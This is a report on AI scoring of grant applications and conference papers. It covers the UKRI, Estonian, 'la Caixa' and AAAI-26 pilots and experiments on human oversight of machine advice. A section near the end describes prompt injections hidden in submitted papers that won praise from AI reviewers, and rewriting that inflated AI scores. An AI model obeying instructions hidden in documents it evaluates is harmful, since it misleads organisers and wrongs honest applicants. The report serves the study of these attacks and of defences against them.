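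NIH is considering a change in the opposite direction. On 14 August 2026 it proposed to stop reporting final scores and percentiles and to put applications in three bands instead. According to Mondaq, the bands are "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter and "not discussed" for the rest. Reviewers would still produce scores, but neither applicants nor the officials who recommend awards would see the final numbers. NIH argues that officials could then give more weight to agency priorities, available money and the needs of the workforce. It asked for comments by 13 October.

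A reasonable argument for bands is that a difference of one or two percentiles means little when reviewers agree so poorly. But the bands have the same errors as the scores they are based on. If two panels' scores correlate at 0.4 and follow a bell curve, the second panel would put only about 43% of the first panel's top quarter in its own top quarter. Reporting each score with a margin of error would show the uncertainty without discarding information.

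Bands also make the choice harder to check. If an institute can fund a tenth of its applications, the top band holds two and a half times as many as it can fund, and officials have to choose among them without knowing the scores. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether a lower-scoring project won. UKRI's approach is easier to check if it publishes the weights. The weight given to strategic aims would then be known, whereas under the NIH proposal each official could use a different weight without stating it.

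### What experts add to a formula

Meehl recognised that a formula can miss a relevant fact that a person knows. In his example, a formula confidently predicts that a man will go to the cinema this Friday because he goes every week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg would do better to ignore the formula. An expert reviewer may likewise know that another laboratory has just failed with the proposed method, or that a new virus has made a neglected topic urgent. Thelwall and colleagues think that experts may be more open than language models to emerging problems of this kind, although their study did not test this.

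Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. An application that no specialist happens to review therefore has an advantage, which a funder could mistake for merit.

Experts can also, at least in principle, recognise merit in unusual ideas. An AI system trained on past scores learns what successful applications have looked like, so it may give a low score to a good idea that looks different. Human panels have their own conventions and can also miss such ideas, but a panel member who sees the value of one can persuade the others.

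Experts also have the advantage of being personally answerable. They can explain a score, declare a conflict of interest and lose their reputation for abusing the role. This advantage is limited because UKRI does not tell applicants who their outside reviewers were, so those reviewers answer to the funder and not to the person they turned down. Thelwall and colleagues point out that if AI takes over part of the reviewers' work, responsibility shifts from academics to the funding council.

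### The limit of a comparison with past decisions

UKRI's AI trial will measure agreement with past decisions, and those decisions contain chance. Statisticians divide a panel's score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the average score the application would get from a great many similar panels, and E is the luck of having got this one. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. If E is random, the correlation between T and X is the square root of the reliability. For a reliability of 0.4 that is

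√0.4 ≈ 0.63

If T is the application's real merit, an AI system that judged merit perfectly would still correlate with the panel at only 0.63. UKRI might conclude that the system had made many mistakes, even though some of the disagreements would be the panel's mistakes.

Suppose that panels share a bias, such as a preference for famous universities. T then includes that bias as well as merit. A system that has learned the same bias can reach 0.63, while a perfect judge of merit would score lower, so the retrospective trial would rank the biased system higher.

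Applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council show the practical danger of judging AI systems by how closely they match expert scores. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed fellowship applications to the council and found that a woman needed to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compared several language models' scores with the experts' scores on applications to the same council from 1994. The highest correlation was 0.33, for a model given only the titles and summaries. A model that matched the experts perfectly would have had a higher correlation, but it would also have reproduced the penalty for women.

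Thelwall and colleagues made a similar comparison on the UKRI applications. One of UKRI's councils paid for their study, but UKRI has not said that it is the trial it announced. The best of the six open models tested was Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in 2025. The researchers gave it only the sections on the project's vision and approach, asked for a score ten times with different wording and averaged the answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the average outside reviewer score, 0.19 with individual reviewers and 0.17 with the average panel member. If the reviewers' averages are correct, someone who used Gemma to choose the better of two applications would be right between 57% and 61% of the time.

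These figures are low partly because the reviewers' scores are noisy. A single reviewer's reliability is 0.24, so a reviewer's scores correlate at √0.24, or 0.49, with T, the view that reviewers share. This is also the highest correlation to expect between any scorer and one reviewer. Dividing Gemma's 0.19 by 0.49 gives an estimated correlation of 0.38 with T. Gemma was therefore weaker than one reviewer, but the gap is smaller than it might appear from the raw figures.

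The same arithmetic helps assess Thelwall and colleagues' proposal to replace one reviewer with a language model. If the model's random errors are unrelated to the reviewers', the results are as follows.

| Scorers | Estimated correlation with the reviewers' shared view |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and Gemma | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |

Gemma recovers about half of what the funder loses by giving up the third reviewer. The funder would have to rescale Gemma's scores first, because their spread was about a third of the reviewers'. A newer model given the full application might do better. UKRI restricted this study to models that could run offline, to protect confidential ideas.

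A very high correlation between AI and human scores should also worry UKRI, because it publishes summaries of the projects it funds, and these may be in the model's training data. AI may also have written parts of some supposedly human reviews. The Croatian complaints committee had reasonable grounds to suspect that reviewers had used AI tools, and a model could agree with such reviews simply because a similar model wrote them.

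In a better trial, a second panel would score a sample of the same applications without seeing the original results. UKRI could then check whether the AI agrees with the first panel as closely as the second panel does. Experts could also re-read the applications on which the AI and the panel differed most, without knowing which score came from the AI. This would take reviewers' time, but letting a misleading correlation lead UKRI to adopt a bad system or reject a good one would be much worse.

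### Funders that have used AI on applications

The Metascience Unit has also funded a project that will simulate how AI might work inside UKRI's panels. According to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, researchers will test AI as a filter for weak proposals, a third reviewer, a summariser of other reviews and a set of specialised programs that each score one criterion.

The "la Caixa" Foundation trained three language models on past proposals and their review scores. The system flags an application only if all three models place it in the bottom class. Two experienced evaluators then read it, and it goes to full review if either has a reasonable doubt. In 2022 the foundation ran the system alongside its normal process, so it could see how the rejected applications would have fared. The models flagged 116 of 546 applications, and the evaluators overruled them on 30, none of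 which reached the interview stage in the normal process.

The other 86 would have been eliminated, including one project that won funding. With a success rate of about 5%, removing 86 applications at random would have lost about four winners, so the system was probably better than chance, although one case is too few to say by how much. The winner it flagged was unlike the projects the programme usually funds, and both evaluators agreed to discard it. They also discarded another eventual winner, which the system had not flagged and the foundation had mixed in as a check. Human review reduces the risk to unusual ideas, but it failed in these two cases.

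When the foundation put the system into use in 2023, the models flagged 98 of 493 applications, and the evaluators sent 35 of those on to peer review. The other 63 were never peer reviewed, so nobody knows how they would have scored. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues plan to retrain the models every year and to treat applications discarded at this stage as examples of the bottom group. Wrong rejections could then lead the models to repeat the same mistakes. Sending a few randomly chosen flagged applications to full review each year would reveal such mistakes.

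Some evaluators at "la Caixa" doubted that the small saving was worth the trouble and proposed a lottery among the applications that passed the first screening. The foundation refused because about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature. A funder that restricted the lottery to applications near the funding line would avoid that objection and be honest about how little the scores can separate those applications.

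Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a different design, in which AI agents made more than a thousand pairwise comparisons between applications. Ranking a whole pool took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual first round. On more than 200 past applications, the system was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying those that later won funding. The generalists had an advantage in this test because their shortlists had helped determine the winners. The AI may also have had an advantage if its literature searches could find news of past awards, and Stanford Impact Labs does not report whether it prevented this. The organisation's staff still review every proposal.

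AI rejected half the applications to a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The article was published in the same month as UKRI's promise about human judgement. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE, which ran the call, agreed to look again at all the applications after a backlash.

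An AI screen that is tolerable for discarding a few weak applications can be too risky for discarding half of all applications. In the UKRI study, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the reviewers' shared view. If scores follow a bell curve, a system this accurate would lose about 4% of the applications that belong in the best tenth when it removes the lowest-scoring sixth, and about 24% when it removes the lowest-scoring half. Three human reviewers removing half would lose about 5%.

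### The dispute in Estonia

The Estonian Research Council is running a test much like the one UKRI has announced. It has AI assess projects that experts have already evaluated, then compares the results. In November 2026 Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, raised objections to the plan, which ERR News' *Prorector* reports in detail. She wanted to know what task the AI would perform, where the council would process unpublished ideas and by what standard it would judge the results, but she did not oppose using AI.

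Kristiina Tõnnisson, the council's director, replied that the council was only doing a trial run for an experiment and had left out any project whose research team objected. The council uses large language models in closed environments, because systems developed for Estonia had performed considerably worse. She said the experiment was meant to investigate the fear that AI would favour familiar ideas over original ones. The council hoped to reach its first conclusions before Christmas.

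The reply on originality is reasonable but incomplete, because a comparison with past expert scores can't reveal a bias that the experts share. The council would need people to re-examine unusual applications, especially those to which both the experts and the AI gave low scores.

Moora's objection about responsibility is harder to answer with an experiment. She argued that experts are personally responsible for their assessments, whereas it is difficult to know what considerations lie behind an AI-generated one. A rejected applicant might then be unable to show that the decision contained an error, and a court might be unable to review it. Tõnnisson's reported replies do not settle who would be responsible for such a decision.

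Moora also warned that researchers might start writing for the algorithm instead of for experts in their field. Neither the Estonian test nor UKRI's can measure this, because the people who wrote the past applications did not expect an AI system to score them.

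## AI reviews alongside human reviews at the AAAI-26 conference

Large computer science conferences can test AI reviewing on new work instead of past applications. Thousands of researchers submit papers by the same deadline, and reviewers score them on published criteria. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a major AI conference, has reviewers score significance, novelty, soundness, relevance and clarity, according to its latest call for papers. At its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, people and an AI system reviewed the same papers in parallel.

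The process resembles a public tender in most ways, but not all. AAAI tells authors that committee members do not simply average the reviewers' scores, so no fixed formula determines the result. A rejected paper can also be submitted to another conference a few months later, whereas a firm that loses a ten-year contract has to wait ten years to bid for it again.

### How the pilot worked

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe adding one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track.

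GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable model, wrote the AI reviews. It misread equations and tables in PDF files, so software first converted each paper into structured text, and GPT-5 worked from both the PDF and the text. It examined the paper in five stages: the story (the problem and the claimed contribution), the presentation, the evaluations, the correctness and the significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. A second OpenAI model looked for problems such as biased judgements or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. Producing all the reviews took less than a day.

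The AI review contained no score or recommendation. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, the senior committee members who decided which papers advanced to a second phase could read it as soon as it was ready. Ordinary reviewers and authors saw it only when a paper failed the first phase or, if it advanced, when the authors could reply. By then the reviewers had submitted their own scores, although they could still change them. After the discussion, the senior members also received an AI summary of where the reviews agreed and differed.

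People still did the scoring, since nobody saw an AI score. Leaving out the score removes the most obvious anchor, but a list of faults can also lower a reader's opinion of a paper. In a survey after the reviews, 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation.

The AI review was most likely to do unnoticed harm in the first phase, when senior members read it beside as few as two human reviews and authors whose papers were rejected could not reply. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that authors may rebut an AI review just as they would a human one, but this helps only those whose papers advance past the first phase.

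The computing cost less than $1 a paper, or under $23,000 for the round, not counting the time people spent building and checking the system. OpenAI donated the credits as a sponsor. The system would have been affordable without the donation, but OpenAI stood to benefit from a successful pilot, and its models also helped to evaluate it.

### The test with planted errors

Biswas and colleagues took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, insert 783 errors, one at a time. The errors included removing an important comparison and misinterpreting the data. A language model then judged whether each review had identified the error. The researchers compared the full system with a single prompt that just asked for a review.

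| Type of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| **All** | **43%** | **64%** |

A public body that pastes bids into a chatbot should therefore not expect the results of a carefully built system. Even the full system missed more than half of the errors about significance. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of them by itself, but some of its findings were missing from the final review.

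The 64% rate is harder to judge. Two people independently checked 35 of the planted errors and agreed that only 22 were real errors that a reviewer should raise. A reviewer with good judgement would have ignored some of the rest. The researchers did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, so there is no human rate for comparison. They also did not count false alarms, so a system could score well by flagging everything.

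### What authors and reviewers thought

Each review came with a survey questionnaire. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews and 3,825 concerned human ones. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61).

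Respondents preferred the human reviews on the other three. They thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), make technical errors (0.22) and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In the written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. AAAI asks its reviewers to score novelty and significance, among other criteria.

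Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not, but nobody checked whether the technical errors that the AI reviews reported were real. Authors know their own papers well enough to recognise many true errors, so their opinion is some evidence that the reviews were accurate. But they had more reason to resent the human reviews, which carried scores that could lead to a paper's rejection. Respondents also chose whether to take part, knew which reviews came from the AI system, and mostly said they had expected those reviews to be useful.

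The pilot also does not show whether the AI reviews improved the committee's decisions. Every paper in the main track's full review got an AI review, so there was no comparable group without one.

### Model scores and decisions at ICLR

AAAI-26 produced no AI scores to compare with the human ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, published in August, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asked three models to score 300 papers submitted to another AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Of these papers, 100 were rejected, 100 were accepted as posters and 100 were accepted as talks, which is rarer. The researchers matched the three groups by topic, removed any sign of the decision and switched off web search.

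The scale had six permitted ratings, from 0 to 10 in steps of two. These are the median ratings:

| Scorer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, averaged for each paper | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models tended to rate accepted papers above rejected ones, but none distinguished papers accepted as talks from those accepted as posters. A funder that can afford only a few of many good applications needs to make that finer distinction.

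The comparison somewhat favors the human ratings. They helped determine the decisions, so they were bound to match those decisions more closely. Each model also gave a single rating in steps of two, while an average of several people's ratings can show smaller differences. The paper's test statistics fit a sample of about 150 papers better than the stated 300, so the medians are more reliable than the significance levels.

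The models' ratings also differed. A rating of 6 meant just above the threshold for acceptance, so the median rejected paper would have passed on Gemini's ratings but failed on GPT-5.4's and Claude's. A public body that set a pass mark using one model and then switched to another could unintentionally change how many applicants qualify. None of the models gave a rating of 0 or 10, although human reviewers gave both.

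Criticism about missing comparisons with earlier methods appeared more often in the AI reviews, while criticism about heavy computing requirements appeared more often in the human reviews. Two scorers can therefore give a paper the same number for different reasons, which matters to an author who wants to know what to fix.

### The case against automating review

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They say that a review system must at least preserve the diversity of expert opinion and resist gaming, and that current AI reviewers do neither.

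The measure of diversity was how similar the texts of reviews were. When AI systems reviewed 60 ICLR papers, their reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more alike than human reviews were. The systems may have found the same real faults, which would be a good sign, but their reviews of different papers were also more alike, by 37% for GPT-5.1 and 18% for Claude, partly because the models reused generic questions. Among real ICLR reviews, the gap was much smaller, about 4%. Detection software classed 21% of those reviews as fully AI-generated, so many reviewers were already using AI without a pilot.

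Baumann and colleagues also compared the scores in real reviews with ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-generated review. Human scores ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the scores in AI-generated reviews. Some of that gap may arise because the human averages probably covered more reviews per paper and were therefore less noisy.

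The AAAI pilot addresses part of this argument. Baumann and colleagues tested AI reviewers that used a single prompt, and the test with planted errors showed that a system with several stages can do much better. AAAI also added one AI review to a set of human reviews, which preserves the range of human opinion. Among committee members who responded, 47% said the AI review raised concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, while 49% said it missed points that a human would probably have caught. These answers suggest that the two kinds of review are more useful together than either is alone.

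The pilot offers much less evidence about gaming. AAAI says it tested its system's safeguards against known attacks, but Biswas and colleagues report no results from those tests. Leaving out scores does remove the easiest target for gaming.

Baumann and colleagues accept that human review is a weak standard. They cite an experiment at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which found that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. They demand evidence before deployment, and NeurIPS is now collecting some. It has randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, to use AI however they choose, or to work with structured AI help. Senior members then judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Unlike the AAAI pilot, this design can show whether AI help improves reviews.

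### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

According to The Japan Times, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found in July 2025 that 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries contained instructions hidden from human readers and meant to win praise from AI reviewers. The cheating came from people whose work was being judged, though those who run a scoring system can also rig it.

Baumann and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which hidden instructions manipulated AI reviewers. There is better evidence on how often models follow such instructions than on how much the instructions raise scores. Before the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the organisers tested harmless hidden instructions designed to leave a recognisable trace in any review a model wrote. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models followed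 them more than 80% of the time. This shows that many models failed to separate the document they were reading from the instructions they should follow. It does not show how often cheating works, because a model that adds a harmless phrase might still refuse to inflate a score.

Conferences have responded with rules and penalties. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls a hidden request for a favourable review scientific misconduct, even where reviewers may not use AI, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer must not accept it. In 2025 the organisers found a handful of cases among papers they had already accepted. They reported the authors but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. Penalties have since become harsher, and those for AAAI's 2027 conference range from rejection to a ban of several years.

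ICML also used its own hidden markers and found 795 reviews by 506 people who had used AI after agreeing not to. It rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of them. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of any false accusation at 0.0001. They acknowledge that a careful reviewer could easily evade the check, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

NeurIPS adopted a similar check this year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, found the hidden text in a paper and at first rejected the paper because he thought the authors were cheating. He withdrew the rejection after seeing the same text in a second paper. He also objected that setting a trap for reviewers presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah,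 who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

### Writing to please the machine

An applicant can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite the 60 ICLR papers without adding experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, AI reviewers' scores rose an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. The increase tended to be larger when the reviewer was a GPT model, like the models that did the rewriting, which fits the preference for machine-written text described earlier. One of the four prompts explicitly asked the rewriting model to trick the reviewer, but scores rose with the others too.

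Some of the rewriting may have made the papers clearer, which deserves credit. But most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or more emphatic wording, and the more substantial ones often added interpretations that the results did not support.

An increase of 0.45 on that scale equals 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If polishing the wall's proposal added 5 points on every criterion in the flood example, the wall's total would rise from 65 to 70, which is higher than the wetlands' total. The rewriting cost about $0.25 a paper.

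Applicants have long tried to win over human reviewers too. They cite the people most likely to read their work, repeat a funder's favourite phrases and hire professional grant writers. Some trade favourable reviews. AAAI (2026) set the main matching process for its 2027 conference to prevent two authors from reviewing each other's papers if both had asked to. It also promised to audit the reviews in any such pairs that remained.

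Tailoring a paper to human reviewers is difficult because authors rarely know who will review it, and reviewers' preferences differ. An applicant who knows which model will do the scoring can privately test drafts on it until the score stops rising. AAAI did not let authors test papers on its review system before submitting, but anyone could use GPT-5. Biswas and colleagues withheld their exact prompts to make such testing harder. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts so that outsiders can check them for bias. A public body faces the same conflict and also owes reasons to the people it turns down. It could publish the criteria, weights and test results but show the prompts only to an independent auditor.

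If every applicant used the same kind of rewriting, much of the advantage would cancel out, but the applications would become harder to tell apart. The 60 rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were. Applicants would also learn which criticisms appear most often in a model's reviews. If most are about too few comparisons with earlier methods and few are about computing costs, authors will work on the comparisons and neglect the costs.

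### Why one model's weakness affects every submission

Averaging reduces only the errors that scorers do not share, and Baumann and colleagues argue that AI systems trained on similar data share more of theirs than human reviewers do. If each scorer's random error has a standard deviation of σ and the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of k scorers has a standard deviation of

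σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Suppose each scorer's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points. If three scorers' errors are unrelated, the average of their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to about 4.1 points, and adding more scorers of the same kind can never bring it below about 3.5.

The AAAI-26 system shows how a single design choice can affect the review of every paper. The system was instructed to ignore preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, when it looked for earlier work. It was therefore likely to miss any overlap between a submission and an idea that had appeared only in a preprint. Among several human reviewers, one might well have read the preprint. Relying on a single model also makes manipulation easier to repeat, because a trick that fools the model can help everyone who learns it,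 while a trick that fools one human reviewer may fail on the next.

A weakness shared by all the AI reviews is easier to find and repair than the separate weaknesses of thousands of human reviewers. Biswas and colleagues ran the main review stages on 30% of the papers and inspected the results before continuing, which gave them a chance to catch a common fault early. No organiser could test 28,000 committee members this way. But repairing the system halfway through a round means that different versions score different applicants, and AAAI had promised not to update its review system during the round. A public body that relies on one model should decide beforehand what to do if it finds a serious fault after scoring half the applications. Scoring them all again is the fairest answer, and it is affordable at about a dollar each.

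## Experiments on people who review machine advice

Public bodies that use AI scores often promise that a person will check them. This check helps only if the person can tell wrong scores from right ones. Automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong scores, while algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, leads them to reject good ones. Experiments have found both, sometimes in the same group of people.

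### Stereotypes and biased advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 citizens were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which the researchers interpreted as a lack of automation bias. But the result would have been the same if participants had trusted algorithms and experts too much, and to the same degree.

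The second experiment, with 904 citizens, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a machine or a person had made it. This selective adherence means that review can make fair scores unfair. Suppose a machine wrongly gives low scores to ten minority applicants and ten majority applicants. A reviewer who corrects three of the minority scores and six of the majority scores leaves seven errors in the minority group and four in the majority group.

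The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that took nationality into account. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials elsewhere may behave more like the Dutch citizens.

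The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals handle openly biased advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and the Centre's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, followed in 2025. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The applicants had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

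About a third of the professionals worked alone. The others saw grades from one of two simple AI systems, which were not language models. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which one they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

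The professionals followed both systems equally, so the warning made no difference. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This limited influence still changed their overall preference. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither gender, and those with the generic system favoured men.

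Most of the professionals would also have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion. However, the applicants came from the pool of 528 people whose data had trained the systems, so the advice was probably better than an employer would get about applicants outside that pool.

Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it, so the AI's leanings affected those choices in addition to their own preferences. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences.

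### When review makes scores worse

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. In October 2026 the same researchers released an update, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. Both analyses report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

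| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Human-AI combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human-AI combination compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice usually helps people, but on average people and AI together do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because researchers learn which is better only from the results, and part of the better one's lead may be luck.

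The average also combines two opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both people and AI by 0.46 where people were stronger, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was stronger. In one of the experiments, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

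A little arithmetic shows how easily review can do harm. Let e be the share of machine scores that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right scores that the reviewer spoils. The share of wrong scores after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If one machine score in ten is wrong and the reviewer corrects half of the errors, review helps only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 5.6% of the correct scores. This limit falls as the machine becomes more accurate, to about 1% when one score in fifty is wrong.

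Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to hire worse workers. According to the review, this does not mean that less discretion is better everywhere. The economist Alex Moehring gave AI predictions to fact-checkers and radiologists, with disappointing results, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025).

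Dividing the work is more promising. In the 2026 update, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. For the flood schemes, a machine could extract the purchase prices of the houses while residents judge the riverfront, and neither would review the other's work. The finding about divided work is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. AI agents found and read the papers for the update, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 measurements include the AI working alone.

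### Reviewers with a language model's advice

The experiment closest to scoring bids or grants took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries, for a total of 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, with or without a written rationale.

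Screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, and the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI did better than the people working alone when their decisions were compared with later in-depth evaluations by experts. The written rationale increased agreement with the AI but did not improve the decisions, and it may have led screeners to reject more of the unusual entries with high potential.

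An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), separates objective criteria from subjective ones. On objective criteria, seeing the AI's rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, screeners who saw the rationale followed the AI 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only its recommendation, and experts were as susceptible as non-experts. This is awkward for a public body that relies on people for value judgements, because a fluent argument swayed screeners most on the criteria they could not check against facts.

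*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (February 2026) reports a tournament in which people and language models ranked new ventures before anyone knew how they would fare. Language models put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 60% for the strongest human. Simply combining human and AI rankings did not beat the best model alone, and using a person as the final filter can add noise, according to the paper.

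That warning applies to forecasts with a clear outcome and standardised information. The market eventually showed which ventures people wanted to fund, but it can't show how much a town should value its wetlands. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which officials review a 2026 model's support scores for real public options.

### Why the order of viewing matters

Anchoring works even when the first number is meaningless. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. An AI system's score is a more persuasive anchor because it usually contains some real information.

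Anchoring also makes a second opinion less useful. For two ratings whose errors each have variance s² and correlate at r, the earlier formula for averaged scores leaves a variance of

s²(1 + r) / 2

Averaging two scorers with uncorrelated errors halves the error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, nine tenths of the variance remains, so the second scorer adds almost nothing. The results below show how this affects the decision in the flood table, with the same random errors as before.

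| Ratings behind each support score | Variance left | Chance that the wall wins by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 30% |
| Two, r = 0.8 | 90% | 29% |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 75% | 28% |
| Two, r = 0 | 50% | 23% |

The reviewer's and the machine's errors can correlate even when they score a bid separately, because both may rely on the same misleading passage. Showing the reviewer the machine's score increases this correlation.

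Suppose a machine gives the wetlands 52 on risk reduction and an engineer working alone would give them 60. The average is 56, and the wetlands beat the wall overall by 65.4 to 65. If the engineer sees the 52 first and moves halfway towards it, she writes down 56. The average falls to 54, and the wall wins by 65 to 64.6. The machine's opinion then counts for three quarters of the combined risk score, although the council believes it gave the two opinions equal weight. If the errors in the two original opinions were unrelated and equally large, the combined score would have 62.5% of the error variance of a single opinion, instead of the 50% it would have if the engineer had scored alone.

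The engineer's 56 was a reasonable score, and using it alone would have given the same result as averaging two independent scores. The problem is counting it as an independent second opinion. Anchoring also hides disagreement, because it shrinks the gap between the two scores from eight points to four and makes the council less likely to ask why they differ. If the machine undervalues every wetland scheme in the same way, half of that error passes into the engineer's score each time.

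### Green's case against relying on human oversight

These findings also matter for the law. Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight legitimise tools that governments should not be using.

He starts from the premise that governments use human oversight to answer doubts about algorithms. Of the 41 policy documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. The premise now has more support. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses.

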